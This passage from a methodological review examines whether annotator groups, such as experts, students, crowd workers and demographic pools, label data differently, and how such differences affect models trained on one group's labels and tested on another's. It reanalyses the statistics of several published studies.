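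The gap of 0.05 is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26, so we can infer very little about how well the majority label represents an annotator from whether that person is Black or White. Much of the variation within groups could be noise. Each person labelled about 40 texts on average, and if a kappa from 100 items has a standard error of 0.11, as in the first example of two annotators, one from 40 items has a standard error of about 0.17.

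The statistical evidence is also weak. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested race, politics and gender separately, and the overall result for race (p = 0.02) would not be significant after a standard correction for three tests. The test's reported degrees of freedom imply about 2,390 scores, more than the number of annotators in the dataset. If the test included some annotators more than once, the true p-value would be higher.

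This design is weaker than a replication because different annotators labelled different texts. It also compares each person with a majority that includes their own label, which has considerable weight when each text has about four labels. This comparison cannot show whether the lower figure comes from a different view of sentiment or from less consistent labels. A normalised cross-kappa would show that, but it requires at least two Black and two White annotators to label the same texts.

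Based on their results, Prabhakaran and colleagues rightly recommend that dataset creators publish individual labels and, where they can do so responsibly, information about the annotators. Without these data, nobody can later check whether groups of annotators differ.

### From two sets of labels to a model

We can use a replication to estimate how well a perfect model of one group would do on another. If a model predicted exactly what share of raters in Mexico City would see awe in each video, its predictions would correlate at about 0.69 with the corresponding shares in Budapest. Their correlation with a single Budapest rater's labels would be about 0.69 × √0.117, or 0.24, compared with a cross-kappa of 0.08 between individual raters in the two cities. For contentment, a perfect model of Mexico City would be useless in Kuala Lumpur, because the two cities' underlying views are unrelated.

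A model's errors can hide a difference between annotator groups. For example, students and crowd workers might both consider slurs toxic but disagree about sarcasm. A model trained on the students' labels that learned only to detect slurs would do equally well on both groups. A model that also learned the students' view of sarcasm would do better on the students' labels and could do worse on the crowd workers' labels. The same two sets of labels could therefore produce a small or a large transfer gap, depending on what the model learned.

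## A simulated transfer between experts, students and crowd workers

A trained model can do badly on another group's labels because the groups differ or because the model is poor. Romberg and colleagues ruled out the second cause by simulating a model that reproduces one group's ratings of argument quality exactly. They compared those ratings with another group's, so any error should come from the change of annotators.

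This kind of experiment requires individual ratings from at least two groups that rated the same arguments. Romberg and colleagues reviewed 103 datasets, of which only 24 include individual labels. They highlight just two of these for having different groups label the same items.

### The Dagstuhl and GAQ corpora

The Dagstuhl corpus contains 320 texts from online debate portals. Three experts rated each argument from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on 15 qualities, using definitions they had helped to develop. Other projects then collected ratings of the same texts from 102 crowd workers, ten per argument, and from 108 undergraduates, up to ten per argument. Romberg and colleagues used the 304 texts that the experts considered arguments.

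*Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020) introduced the larger Grammarly Argument Quality Corpus (GAQ). It has 5,285 texts from debate forums, a question-and-answer site and restaurant reviews, rated on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high". The experts were three trained linguists, and the crowd was a pool of 24 workers. Texts rated by both groups have ten crowd ratings but only one to three expert ratings.

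The simulation covers the four qualities that both corpora share:

- Cogency is whether the reasons are believable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion.
- Effectiveness is how well the argument persuades its audience.
- Reasonableness is whether it helps to resolve the issue in a way that the audience can accept.
- Overall quality is a single rating of the whole argument.

Romberg and colleagues took 538 arguments from GAQ that both experts and crowd workers had rated. Lauscher and colleagues list 538 such texts from debate forums, plus 500 answers and 100 reviews, so the simulation apparently covers only the debate posts. The two groups agreed least on these posts. For overall quality, alpha between the experts' average rating and the crowd's was 0.19 for debate posts, 0.33 for reviews and 0.53 for answers. A simulation that included the answers would probably have shown smaller differences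 between the groups.

### Agreement within and across the groups

Romberg and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each group and for each combination of groups:

| Raters | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dagstuhl experts | 0.372 | 0.314 | 0.437 | 0.443 |
| Dagstuhl students | 0.230 | 0.208 | 0.197 | 0.233 |
| Dagstuhl crowd | 0.099 | 0.107 | 0.111 | 0.140 |
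| Dagstuhl experts and students | 0.114 | 0.098 | 0.134 | 0.126 |
| Dagstuhl experts and crowd | 0.129 | 0.121 | 0.143 | 0.180 |
| Dagstuhl students and crowd | 0.060 | 0.072 | 0.071 | 0.083 |
| GAQ experts | 0.175 | 0.272 | 0.258 | 0.254 |
| GAQ crowd | 0.156 | 0.148 | 0.154 | 0.173 |
| GAQ experts and crowd | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.150 | 0.165 |

Even the Dagstuhl experts, who developed the definitions, reached an alpha of only 0.443 for overall quality. Romberg and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that people judge arguments subjectively. They also conclude that disagreement across groups is high, because every combination of groups has a lower alpha than its most consistent group.

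That second conclusion doesn't follow, because the alpha for a combination isn't a measure of cross-group agreement. It pools all the raters and compares every pair of them, including pairs from the same group. With three experts and ten crowd workers, there are 78 pairs of raters per argument:

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Two experts | 3 |
| Two crowd workers | 45 |
| One expert and one crowd worker | 30 |

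Only 30 of the 78 pairs, or 38%, match an expert with a crowd worker. More than half of the 78 are pairs of crowd workers, so the pooled alpha will be low whenever crowd workers disagree among themselves, even if they agree well with the experts.

We can estimate the cross-group agreement by treating the pooled alpha as a weighted average:

pooled α ≈ (3 × α within experts + 45 × α within crowd + 30 × α across groups) / 78

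This is an approximation, because each alpha has its own chance term. For overall quality on Dagstuhl, the formula gives an alpha of about 0.21 between an expert and a crowd worker. If the groups had the same underlying view of every argument, this alpha could be at most about √(0.443 × 0.140), or 0.25, by the reasoning behind normalised cross-kappa. At that maximum, the pooled alpha would be about 0.19, only slightly above the actual 0.180. The apparent drop from 0.443 therefore comes almost entirely from disagreement among the crowd workers.

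The other qualities give a similar but weaker result. Estimated agreement between experts and crowd workers is 0.12 to 0.16, which is between 67% and 78% of the maximum. The table repeats the calculation for overall quality with each pair of groups. It assumes three student ratings per argument, for a reason explained below:

| Groups | Pooled alpha | Estimated alpha across groups | Maximum for groups with the same view |
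|---|---|---|---|
| Dagstuhl experts and crowd | 0.180 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Dagstuhl experts and students | 0.126 | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| Dagstuhl students and crowd | 0.083 | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| GAQ experts and crowd | 0.165 | 0.13 to 0.14 | 0.21 |

The range for GAQ covers the cases of one and three experts per argument. None of these estimates has a confidence interval, and a difference as small as that between 0.21 and 0.25 could easily be due to chance.

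### Students who agree only with each other

The estimates for the students depend on how many of them rated each argument, which is reported only as "up to ten". One check is alpha for all three groups together, which Romberg and colleagues report as 0.115 for overall quality. Adding up the estimates for every kind of pair gives 0.117 with three student ratings per argument and 0.085 with ten, so the typical number was probably closer to three. Ten ratings would only change the estimated alpha between experts and students from −0.02 to −0.07, so the conclusion is much the same either way.

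The students' ratings are essentially unrelated to those of the experts or the crowd for all four qualities, with estimates between −0.02 and 0.01 if there were three ratings per argument. Yet the students agreed with each other more than the crowd workers did, so they must have been responding to something in the texts.

The students may really have had a different idea of a good argument. Raters in Kuala Lumpur and Mexico City differed in the same way over contentment, but they agreed well about many other emotions. Most people would presumably give low ratings to at least the incoherent or irrelevant arguments, and this alone would produce some agreement between groups.

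A mix-up in the data would also produce this pattern. If the students' ratings were matched to the wrong arguments when the files were combined, the students would still agree with each other, but their agreement with everyone else would disappear. A researcher can't tell a mix-up from a real difference of view using the alphas alone, so before drawing conclusions about students, they should check a few arguments by hand, for example by seeing whether the texts that students rated lowest are weak.

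### The "perfect" model

Romberg and colleagues simulated the transfer with two kinds of model. The first outputs the training group's average rating for each argument, and they scored it by mean absolute error (MAE) against the other group's averages. The second predicts the full label distribution, and they scored it by the Wasserstein distance from the other group's distribution.

Suppose three experts rate an argument 1, 1 and 2, while four crowd workers rate it 1, four rate it 2 and two rate it 3. The experts' average is 1.33 and the crowd's is 1.80, so a model that perfectly predicts the experts' average has an error of 0.47 when tested against the crowd's. The Wasserstein distance between the two groups' ratings is |0.67 − 0.40| + |1 − 0.80|, which is also 0.47.

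The simulation involved no training, so a lack of training data could not distort the result. But unlike in a real transfer, the gap between experts and crowd workers is the same whichever group the simulated model learns from.

Each cell of the table gives the MAE followed by the mean Wasserstein distance:

| Groups | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dagstuhl experts and students | 0.697 / 0.159 | 0.714 / 0.155 | 0.605 / 0.161 | 0.686 / 0.158 |
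| Dagstuhl experts and crowd | 0.499 / 0.195 | 0.530 / 0.194 | 0.463 / 0.184 | 0.430 / 0.179 |
| Dagstuhl students and crowd | 0.507 / 0.164 | 0.470 / 0.169 | 0.454 / 0.162 | 0.480 / 0.163 |
| GAQ experts and crowd | 0.697 / 0.111 | 0.751 / 0.122 | 0.629 / 0.110 | 0.659 / 0.109 |

Romberg and colleagues conclude that, in the worst cases, even a model that has perfectly learned one group's averages can't achieve an MAE below 0.714 on Dagstuhl or 0.751 on GAQ. When they plotted the groups' average ratings of overall quality on Dagstuhl against each other, they found a common trend for experts and crowd workers but effectively random results for the other two pairs of groups. They also observe that the Wasserstein distance is highest where the MAE is lower, and infer that the groups disagree systematically.

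The errors in the two worst cases are similar in absolute size, but the Dagstuhl error is much larger relative to its scale. The Dagstuhl scale runs from 1 to 3, so an error of 0.714 is 36% of its range. The GAQ scale has five points, so an error of 0.751 is 19% of its range.

### How much of the error is sampling noise

The simulated model counts as perfect because it exactly reproduces the ratings of the particular people who labeled each argument, including their mistakes and personal quirks. A trained model can't predict these for a new argument and would do better to ignore them.

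An example from the GAQ pilot studies shows how large this effect can be. In a debate about whether governments may censor speech, one post defended censorship, probably ironically ("Everyone wins"). Three linguists rated its effectiveness 1, 5 and 2. The one who gave it a 1 had not noticed any irony, while the one who gave it a 5 thought the irony made the point well. The simulated model would predict exactly their average, 2.67, which has a standard error of 1.2 points. If only one of the three had rated the post, the "perfect" prediction would have been 1, 2 or 5.

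The alphas make it possible to estimate the noise floor. Alpha is roughly the share of the variance in ratings that comes from lasting differences between arguments, so 1 − α is the share that comes from differences between raters of the same argument. Suppose that individual ratings of overall quality on Dagstuhl have a total variance of 0.5 in each group. (It would be 0.67 if all three ratings were equally common.) With three experts and ten crowd workers, the variance of the noise in the gap is:

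(1 − 0.443) × 0.5 / 3 + (1 − 0.140) × 0.5 / 10 ≈ 0.136

Under a normal approximation, this produces an MAE of about 0.29 between groups with no true differences. The actual MAE was 0.430, so noise accounts for about half of the total squared gap. The true total variance is uncertain, but values of 0.4 and 0.67 would still give MAEs of 0.26 and 0.34 from noise alone.

More than two thirds of this noise comes from having only three experts. A model that learned the experts' underlying averages, instead of copying three ratings, would avoid that part. Under the same assumptions, its MAE against the crowd would be about 0.35. Therefore, neither 0.430 nor the other figures in the table are lower bounds for a trained model.

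A program that ignored the text and gave every argument the crowd's overall average might do better still, because crowd workers disagree so much that their averages for different arguments are all fairly similar. On the same assumptions, its MAE would be about 0.27, which is lower than that of the perfect model of the experts, even though it couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones. When the target group's averages vary this little, MAE mostly measures whether the predictions have the right level and spread, so it needs to be reported with a constant baseline and a correlation.

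For GAQ, noise may explain most of the gap. Suppose the ratings of overall quality have a total variance of 1, a standard deviation of one point on the five-point scale. The noise floor then depends heavily on the number of experts:

| Raters per argument | MAE from noise alone |
|---|---|
| 3 experts and 10 crowd workers | 0.46 |
| 1 expert and 10 crowd workers | 0.73 |
| Half of the arguments of each kind | 0.59 |
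| Reported MAE | 0.659 |

Of the 1,200 debate posts that experts rated, half had one expert rating and half had three. If the jointly rated posts had the same mix, groups with identical views would have an MAE of about 0.59, not far below the reported 0.659. A total variance of 1.3 instead of 1 would be enough to explain all of the reported MAE. The raw ratings would be enough to determine whether the groups' views actually differ.

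Noise alone cannot explain the gap between Dagstuhl experts and students. With three raters in each group and a variance of 0.5, noise would produce an MAE of about 0.37, but the reported MAE for overall quality is 0.686. Pairing each expert average with the student average for a randomly chosen argument would give about 0.60. The error above 0.60 suggests that one group also rated arguments higher in general. If so, subtracting a constant would remove that part of the error, but a model of the experts would still not help predict which arguments the students preferred.

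### Distances that are too small

A more basic problem is that all 16 Wasserstein distances in the table are smaller than the matching MAEs, usually by a factor of more than two. A mean Wasserstein distance measured in rating points can't be smaller than the matching MAE.

Researchers sometimes divide a distance by the range of the scale so that it runs from 0 to 1. To allow for this, we can divide the MAE by 2 for Dagstuhl and by 4 for GAQ:

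| Groups, overall quality | MAE | MAE divided by range | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dagstuhl experts and students | 0.686 | 0.343 | 0.158 |
| Dagstuhl experts and crowd | 0.430 | 0.215 | 0.179 |
| Dagstuhl students and crowd | 0.480 | 0.240 | 0.163 |
| GAQ experts and crowd | 0.659 | 0.165 | 0.109 |

The reported distances are still too small, also for the other three qualities. Dividing by the number of points on the scale (3 or 5) doesn't resolve the mismatch either. For overall quality, the MAE would be 0.229 between Dagstuhl experts and students and 0.132 for GAQ, both above the reported distances.

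One possible cause is passing shares to SciPy's distance function as if they were ratings. In the example with three experts and ten crowd workers, the correct distance is 0.47. Passing only the two lists of shares (0.67, 0.33 and 0 for the experts, and 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 for the crowd) returns about 0.18, close to the figures for Dagstuhl experts and crowd workers. But one matching example is weak evidence, and many other errors or unusual scalings could also produce small numbers.

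The paper doesn't specify the units of the distance or the software used, so the cause is unclear. Romberg and colleagues have put their analysis notebook in a public repository, where others can check the calculation, but rerunning it requires requesting the raw ratings from the original projects.

The inference to systematic disagreement relies on comparing the distances with the MAEs, and at least one of these two sets of figures must be wrong or on an unstated scale. Until someone resolves the conflict, the figures don't support the inference. The pattern also doesn't hold for every quality. On Dagstuhl, experts and crowd workers have the highest distance for all four qualities, but the lowest MAE only for cogency and overall quality. For effectiveness and reasonableness, students and crowd workers have the lowest MAE.

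Correct distances might still show the same pattern, but for the less interesting reason that crowd workers' ratings of the same argument vary more than experts' do. This would give the two distributions different shapes even if their averages were equal. Only a shuffling test and a split-half check on the raw ratings could show whether the groups differ consistently.

### The effect of simpler instructions

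Even a real gap between experts and crowd workers may depend on how researchers explain the task. Ng, Lauscher and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* before collecting the GAQ ratings. They suspected that the original Dagstuhl task, with its 15 qualities, was too complicated for untrained people.

Over 14 pilot experiments with four linguists, they reduced the 15 ratings to four, reworded the definitions and added examples. They also turned the finer qualities into questions, such as "Are the justifications relevant to the author's point?", which annotators read but did not have to answer. Then they drew 200 arguments at random from the Dagstuhl corpus and collected ten new crowd ratings for each, on the original three-point scale. The table gives alpha between the crowd's ratings and those of the Dagstuhl experts:

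| Quality | Original crowd ratings | New crowd ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Effectiveness | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Reasonableness | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.55 |

These alphas compare the crowd's average with the experts' combined rating, so they are higher than the estimated 0.21 between one expert and one crowd worker. Both columns use the same arguments, expert ratings and number of crowd workers per argument, so the improvement must come from the new instructions, the new workers or both. Ng and colleagues changed the instructions and also recruited native or fluent English speakers through a different project, so they can't separate the two causes.

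Agreement on reasonableness rose especially sharply with the simpler task, reaching the level of agreement on effectiveness. From the original ratings alone, one might have concluded that crowd workers and experts have almost unrelated ideas of what makes an argument reasonable. Romberg and colleagues used those original crowd ratings for Dagstuhl, so part of the transfer error between experts and crowd workers could come from a confusing task. The error might be smaller in a project with clearer instructions.

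## Experiments that train a model on one group and test it on another

A trained model makes errors of its own, unlike the simulated model in Romberg and colleagues' experiment. To separate those errors from the effect of changing groups, researchers train a separate model on each group's labels and test each model on every group's labels, which produces a grid of scores.

### How to read the grid

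An early example is the work of Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?* They used 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each rated for toxicity by about ten crowd workers, and compared men with women. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.494 among the men and 0.468 among the women. For each group, they trained ten classifiers, which were logistic regressions on single words and pairs of words. The table gives the true positive rate, which is the share of the comments labelled toxic that a classifier flagged:

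| Trained on | Tested on men's labels | Tested on women's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Men's labels | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Women's labels | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The test group affected the results more than the training group did. Classifiers trained on women's labels caught slightly more toxic comments than those trained on men's, whoever had labelled the test set, but the difference was only 0.01. Both kinds of classifier did worse when tested on women's labels, by 0.04.

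Neither difference shows whether a classifier learned anything specific to its own group. For that, we can take the average score on own-group labels and subtract the average score on the other group's labels:

(0.46 + 0.43) / 2 − (0.42 + 0.47) / 2 = 0

This own-group advantage is the most useful number in the grid. A better model raises a whole row and noisier test labels lower a whole column, but each row and column contributes one score to each average, so these effects largely cancel out. Here the advantage is zero, because training on women's labels instead of men's raised the score by 0.01 on both women's and men's test labels.

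Noise in the test labels shrinks a model's advantage on its own group. Suppose two groups have opposite majority views on 10% of items and each model predicts its own group's majority view perfectly. With perfect test labels, the advantage is 10 percentage points. If 10% of the test labels are wrong because few people rated each item, a model scores 90% on its own group and 82% on the other, and the advantage falls to 8 points.

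### Why women's labels were harder to predict

Women supplied about a third of the ratings, so a typical comment had perhaps three female raters and six male ones. Binns and colleagues drew ten ratings per comment from each gender at random, with replacement. The women's ten ratings still came from fewer people, which made their labels noisier. If σ² is the variance of individual ratings, the average of ten draws from three people has a variance of about 0.40σ², compared with 0.25σ² for ten draws from six people.

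This kind of noise can lower a classifier's true positive rate a lot while barely changing its true negative rate, the share of harmless comments it doesn't flag. Suppose a group as a whole considers 100 of 1,000 comments toxic, and a classifier flags 50 of those and 10 harmless ones. Its true positive rate is 0.50. If, with few raters, 10 of the toxic comments are labelled harmless and 18 of the harmless ones are labelled toxic, the true positive rate measured against these labels drops to about 0.42, while the true negative rate falls by less than one percentage point. Binns and colleagues found the same pattern, a gap in true positives with no comparable gap in true negatives. Much of the 0.04 difference could therefore come from having fewer women raters rather than from women's views.

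Binns and colleagues also seem to have misread the direction of the difference. The dataset's scale runs from −2 for "very toxic" to 2 for "very healthy", so lower scores mean more toxicity. Women's average scores were 0.043 lower than men's, but Binns and colleagues concluded that women found the comments less toxic. Excell and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Towards Equal Gender Representation in the Annotations of Toxic Language Detection*, read the same data the other way and found that women marked slightly more comments as toxic. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, put the share of comments marked toxic at 16.4% for women and 12.1% for men. The lower true positive rate on women's labels therefore means that the classifiers missed more of what women found toxic, whereas Binns and colleagues wrote that the classifiers wrongly flagged more of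 what women found acceptable.

A model that only counts words might also be too simple to learn a difference in how men and women label comments, even if one exists. These classifiers missed more than half of the comments labelled toxic, so the fact that they did no better on the group they were trained on is weak evidence that the groups agree.

### A fuller grid with equal numbers of raters

Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020) fixed several of these problems in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*. They used labels from the same Wikipedia project on whether a comment contains a personal attack, and kept only comments with at least six raters from each group. They trained 20 classifiers for each group, each time taking labels from a new random choice of six raters per comment. The classifiers used DistilBERT, a compact version of Google's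 2018 language model BERT. DistilBERT is tiny by current standards but works much better than counting words.

The researchers compared groups by gender, first language, age and education, and published F1 scores for every combination of training and test group. The table breaks those scores down as before, with the training effect as the difference between rows and the test effect as the difference between columns.

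| Groups | Alpha within each | Training effect | Test effect | Own-group advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.51 and 0.45 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Native and non-native English speakers | 0.46 and 0.50 | 0.039 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| Under 30 and over 30 | 0.47 and 0.50 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Education up to high school and beyond | 0.49 and 0.48 | 0.039 | 0.017 | 0.008 |

The own-group advantage is at most 0.016. The choice of training group has larger effects, but they don't match the differences in agreement between groups. Alpha differed most between men and women, yet the choice between them as the training group had no effect. The two education groups had almost the same alpha, but classifiers trained on the less educated group's labels scored 0.039 higher. Native speakers agreed with each other less than non-native speakers did, but classifiers trained on native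 speakers' labels scored 0.818 on non-native speakers' labels, compared with 0.786 for classifiers trained on non-native speakers' own labels.

Al Kuwatly and colleagues suggest that native speakers' labels trained better classifiers because native speakers are better at recognising personal attacks. Native speakers may also just be more willing to call a comment an attack. According to Liu and colleagues, they marked 20.0% of comments as attacks, while non-native speakers marked 14.4%. People over 30 marked more than younger people, and people without a bachelor's degree marked more than people with one, although the two papers divide education at different levels. In all three comparisons where the choice of training group made a sizeable difference, the better training labels came from the group that marked more attacks. Classifiers trained on those labels presumably flagged more comments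 and therefore caught more attacks. Lowering the threshold of the other classifiers might have closed much of the gap. Gender doesn't fit this explanation, since women marked more attacks than men but the choice of training group had no effect.

Al Kuwatly and colleagues report a p-value of about 1 in 100 million for age. Their test compares the 20 classifiers trained on one group with the 20 trained on the other, all scored against labels from a mixture of both groups. It therefore tests the training effect, not the own-group advantage. All of the classifiers also learned from the same comments, so the p-value is little evidence of whether the difference would recur with other comments.

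### A grid in which the groups are the same

Results can differ across training and test groups even when the annotators in those groups are alike. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 crowd workers to five versions of a labelling form. One version asked about hate speech and offensive language on a single screen, and the other four asked about them on separate screens, in different orders. All the workers had the same definitions, and three people labelled each of 3,000 Twitter posts in each version.

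Changing the annotation form alone changed the labels. Across its five versions, the share of hate-speech labels ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%, and agreement (alpha) between the majority labels of any two versions was only 0.48 to 0.60. Kern and colleagues trained BERT models on each version and tested them on all five. Scores varied with both the training version and the test version, and the choice of test labels affected AUC, a measure of ranking, more than the choice of training labels did. But models did no better on labels from their own version than on labels from other versions.

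This control is useful in studies of experts and crowd workers because the two groups often label with different software. The layout of a form or annotator fatigue can cause differences between rows or between columns even when the people in the groups don't differ.

The models' predictions also agreed with each other much more than the labels did. For hate speech, alpha between the predictions of models trained on two different versions was 0.75 to 0.84. The earlier calculations on averaging suggest that training removed much of the noise from having three labels per post. Comparing the raw labels would have greatly overstated how much the models' predictions differed.

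### Rater pools chosen by identity

Gender and age may be only weakly related to how people judge toxicity in general. A stronger test would use comments about the annotators' own communities. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) recruited three pools of American raters: one of African Americans, one of LGBTQ people and a control pool of people who were neither. All three pools rated the same 25,500 news comments. The researchers had selected two thirds of these comments because they mentioned one of the two communities. Each comment received five ratings from each pool, on a scale from −2 (very toxic) to 1 (not toxic).

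The overall differences were small. The control pool's odds of rating a comment as more toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool, and not significantly different from those of the African American pool. For about 12% of comments, however, the control pool's average rating differed by at least one point from that of either of the other pools. Of the comments with such a gap, 71% mentioned one of the communities, compared with about half of those with no gap.

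Some of these gaps must be noise. If individual ratings of a comment had a standard deviation of one point, the average ratings of two five-person pools with the same overall views would still differ by a point or more on about 11% of comments. One point is a large standard deviation on a four-point scale, so noise probably explains less than this. But if raters within every pool disagree more about comments on identity, those comments will also produce more large gaps by chance. Goyal and colleagues have published all the individual ratings, so anyone could check this by shuffling raters between the pools.

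They then trained a BERT model on each pool's ratings and tested it on three existing datasets. The table gives the AUC:

| Test set | Control pool | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, a set of hate-speech test cases | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments, news comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The model trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels scored best on the first two test sets and worst on the third. AUC depends only on how a model ranks comments, so a difference in strictness can't explain this. The models learned different things, but there is only one score per pool and test set, so some of the difference may be chance variation in training.

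None of the three pools labelled the test sets, so we can't tell from these scores whether any model was better for its own community. Goyal and colleagues point out that the LGBTQ pool's model sometimes rivals Perspective, Google's toxicity detector, despite having far less training data. But on HateCheck, the control and African American pools' models also beat Perspective's score of 0.664, so that success doesn't depend on who the raters were.

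### Annotators absent from training

The experiments above compare groups, but Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested models on individual annotators whose examples were not in the training data. They used BERT and three language-understanding datasets whose questions have correct answers. They held out every example by certain annotators, trained on the rest, and compared accuracy on the held-out examples with accuracy on a random test set of the same size.

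For OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 percentage points on each of five sets of held-out annotators. For the other two collections, accuracy sometimes fell, by up to 10 points, and sometimes rose, by up to 7.

These are by far the largest losses in this area, but they come from a task in which the annotators wrote the questions as well as the answers. The models could therefore learn each writer's habits and lose that help on a new writer. Someone who only labels comments doesn't add their own writing habits to the text, so the 23-point figure isn't a good estimate of what happens when, say, crowd workers replace experts as labellers.

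Geva and colleagues used a more widely useful method to test whether the held-out annotators had simply written harder questions. They moved 10% to 30% of one annotator's questions into the training set and removed others to keep its size constant. If the questions were inherently hard, this should have made little difference. In two of the collections, accuracy on the annotator's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so the problem was that the annotator's questions were unfamiliar to the model. In the third, MNLI, which is much larger, accuracy hardly changed, so difficulty was the better explanation.

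The same check would work for group transfer. If a model trained on experts' labels does badly on crowd workers' labels, a team could add a few crowd labels to the training data. Quick improvement would suggest that the crowd's labels follow a pattern the model can learn, while no improvement would suggest noise.

### Members and non-members of the groups a post targets

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct recent test of transfer between annotator groups for toxicity labels. It covers 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people, and women. The statements came from an existing machine-generated dataset, and a language model wrote a surrounding conversation for 4,302 of the posts. Three members of the group that a post was about and three non-members rated, on a five-point scale, how toxic it would be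 to that group. Suvarna and colleagues then converted the ratings into yes/no labels.

Members and non-members labelled 27.5% of the posts differently. Alpha for all annotators together ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women, and averaged 0.36. About 40% of posts counted as toxic. Given these figures, if members and non-members had identical views, any two annotators would disagree about 31% of the time. The majority labels of two groups of three annotators would then differ on between 17% of posts, if all posts are equally divisive, and 31%, if some are unanimous and the others split annotators evenly. Noise alone could therefore have produced the 27.5% disagreement.

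The direction of the disagreement is better evidence of a real difference, because noise alone would produce equal disagreement in both directions. Cases where only non-members called a post toxic were more common than cases where only members did, especially for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. For posts about Asian people, non-members more often missed harm that members saw.

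Suvarna and colleagues fine-tuned the same language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on three sets of labels for the same posts. They tested each version on members' labels for 669 other posts:

| Training labels | Accuracy on members' labels |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Non-members | 72.3% |
| Majority of all six annotators | 74.9% |
| Members | 75.2% |

Training on non-members' labels instead of members' labels lowered the score by 2.9 percentage points, or about 19 posts. Most of the improvement over the original model, 8.0 of 10.9 points, came from training on labels regardless of who provided them. Training on members' labels and training on the combined majority labels gave scores 0.3 points apart, a difference of two posts.

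A model that reproduced the non-members' labels perfectly would have agreed with the members on about 72.5% of posts, because the two sets of labels differ on 27.5%. The trained model agreed with the members about as often (72.3%) despite its own errors, probably because it avoided much of the noise in the three-person labels.

The 2.9-point loss could be due to chance. If exactly one of the two models was right on 15% of the test posts, the difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a 95% interval would run from roughly zero to six points. The experiment also produced only one score for each set of labels, and repeated training could easily move that score by a point.

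A more serious limitation is that the test used only members' labels, which is one column of the grid. The results of Al Kuwatly and colleagues show how misleading a single column can be. If they had tested only on native speakers' labels, training on non-native speakers' labels would have appeared to lower performance by 4.6 points, while a test only on non-native speakers' labels would have made training on native speakers' labels appear to raise it by 3.2 points. The own-group advantage was just 0.7 points. Members' labels might likewise be better training data for predicting either group's labels, for example because members read the posts more carefully. Suvarna and colleagues have non-members' labels for the same 669 posts, so testing the existing models on them would show whether this is the case.

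The posts, the base model and the number of annotators per post were the same for members and non-members, so they can't explain the result. But a difference in strictness might explain it, because non-members called more posts toxic. The model trained on their labels may mostly have needed a higher threshold.

### Models tuned on different groups' ratings

The group whose ratings are used to tune a language model can also affect what the model writes. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot replies. They tuned separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, then compared the models' toxicity and emotional awareness. Models tuned on liberals' ratings did better than those tuned on conservatives' ratings by 5.0 percentage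 points. Models tuned on White people's ratings did better than those tuned on Black people's by 4.7 points, and models tuned on women's ratings did better than those tuned on men's by 3.4 points.

Again, the differences between models' scores don't follow the groups' agreement. On toxicity, women and men both had an alpha of 0.38. Black raters had a higher alpha than White raters, 0.44 against 0.35, but the models tuned on their ratings scored lower. Politics was the only comparison in which the group with higher agreement also produced the higher-scoring model.

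These results show which ratings make a model score well on a common measure, not whether the model suits the group whose ratings it learned from. A model that Black raters would prefer could still score lower. Each reply also had only 3.1 raters on average across the whole sample, so the groups must often have rated different replies, a problem that equal numbers of ratings don't remove.

### Experts, students, crowd workers and a language model

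Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) ran the model-training experiment most similar to the simulated transfer, in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*. They collected several sets of labels for the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier task, annotators chose which aspects a sentence evaluates, such as food or service, and whether the opinion is positive, negative or neutral. In the harder task, they also marked the exact phrase that names the aspect.

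Three crowd workers and three students labelled each sentence, and a majority vote decided the final label. Gemma 3, a language model from Google, labelled each sentence five times, also with a majority vote. The expert labels came from one doctoral student who had helped create the original dataset and later revised its labels. Two experienced annotators labelled a separate test set of 924 sentences.

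Donhauser and colleagues trained or prompted four models per task with each set of labels and ran each model five times. The table gives the average loss in F1 compared with using the expert's labels. Agreement is also F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, between pairs of annotators or between pairs of Gemma's runs:

| Source of labels | Agreement, easier task | Average loss | Agreement, harder task | Average loss |
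|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 79.0 | 0.6 | 32.4 | 8.1 |
| Students | 63.4 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 97.2 | 0.9 | 90.2 | 2.7 |

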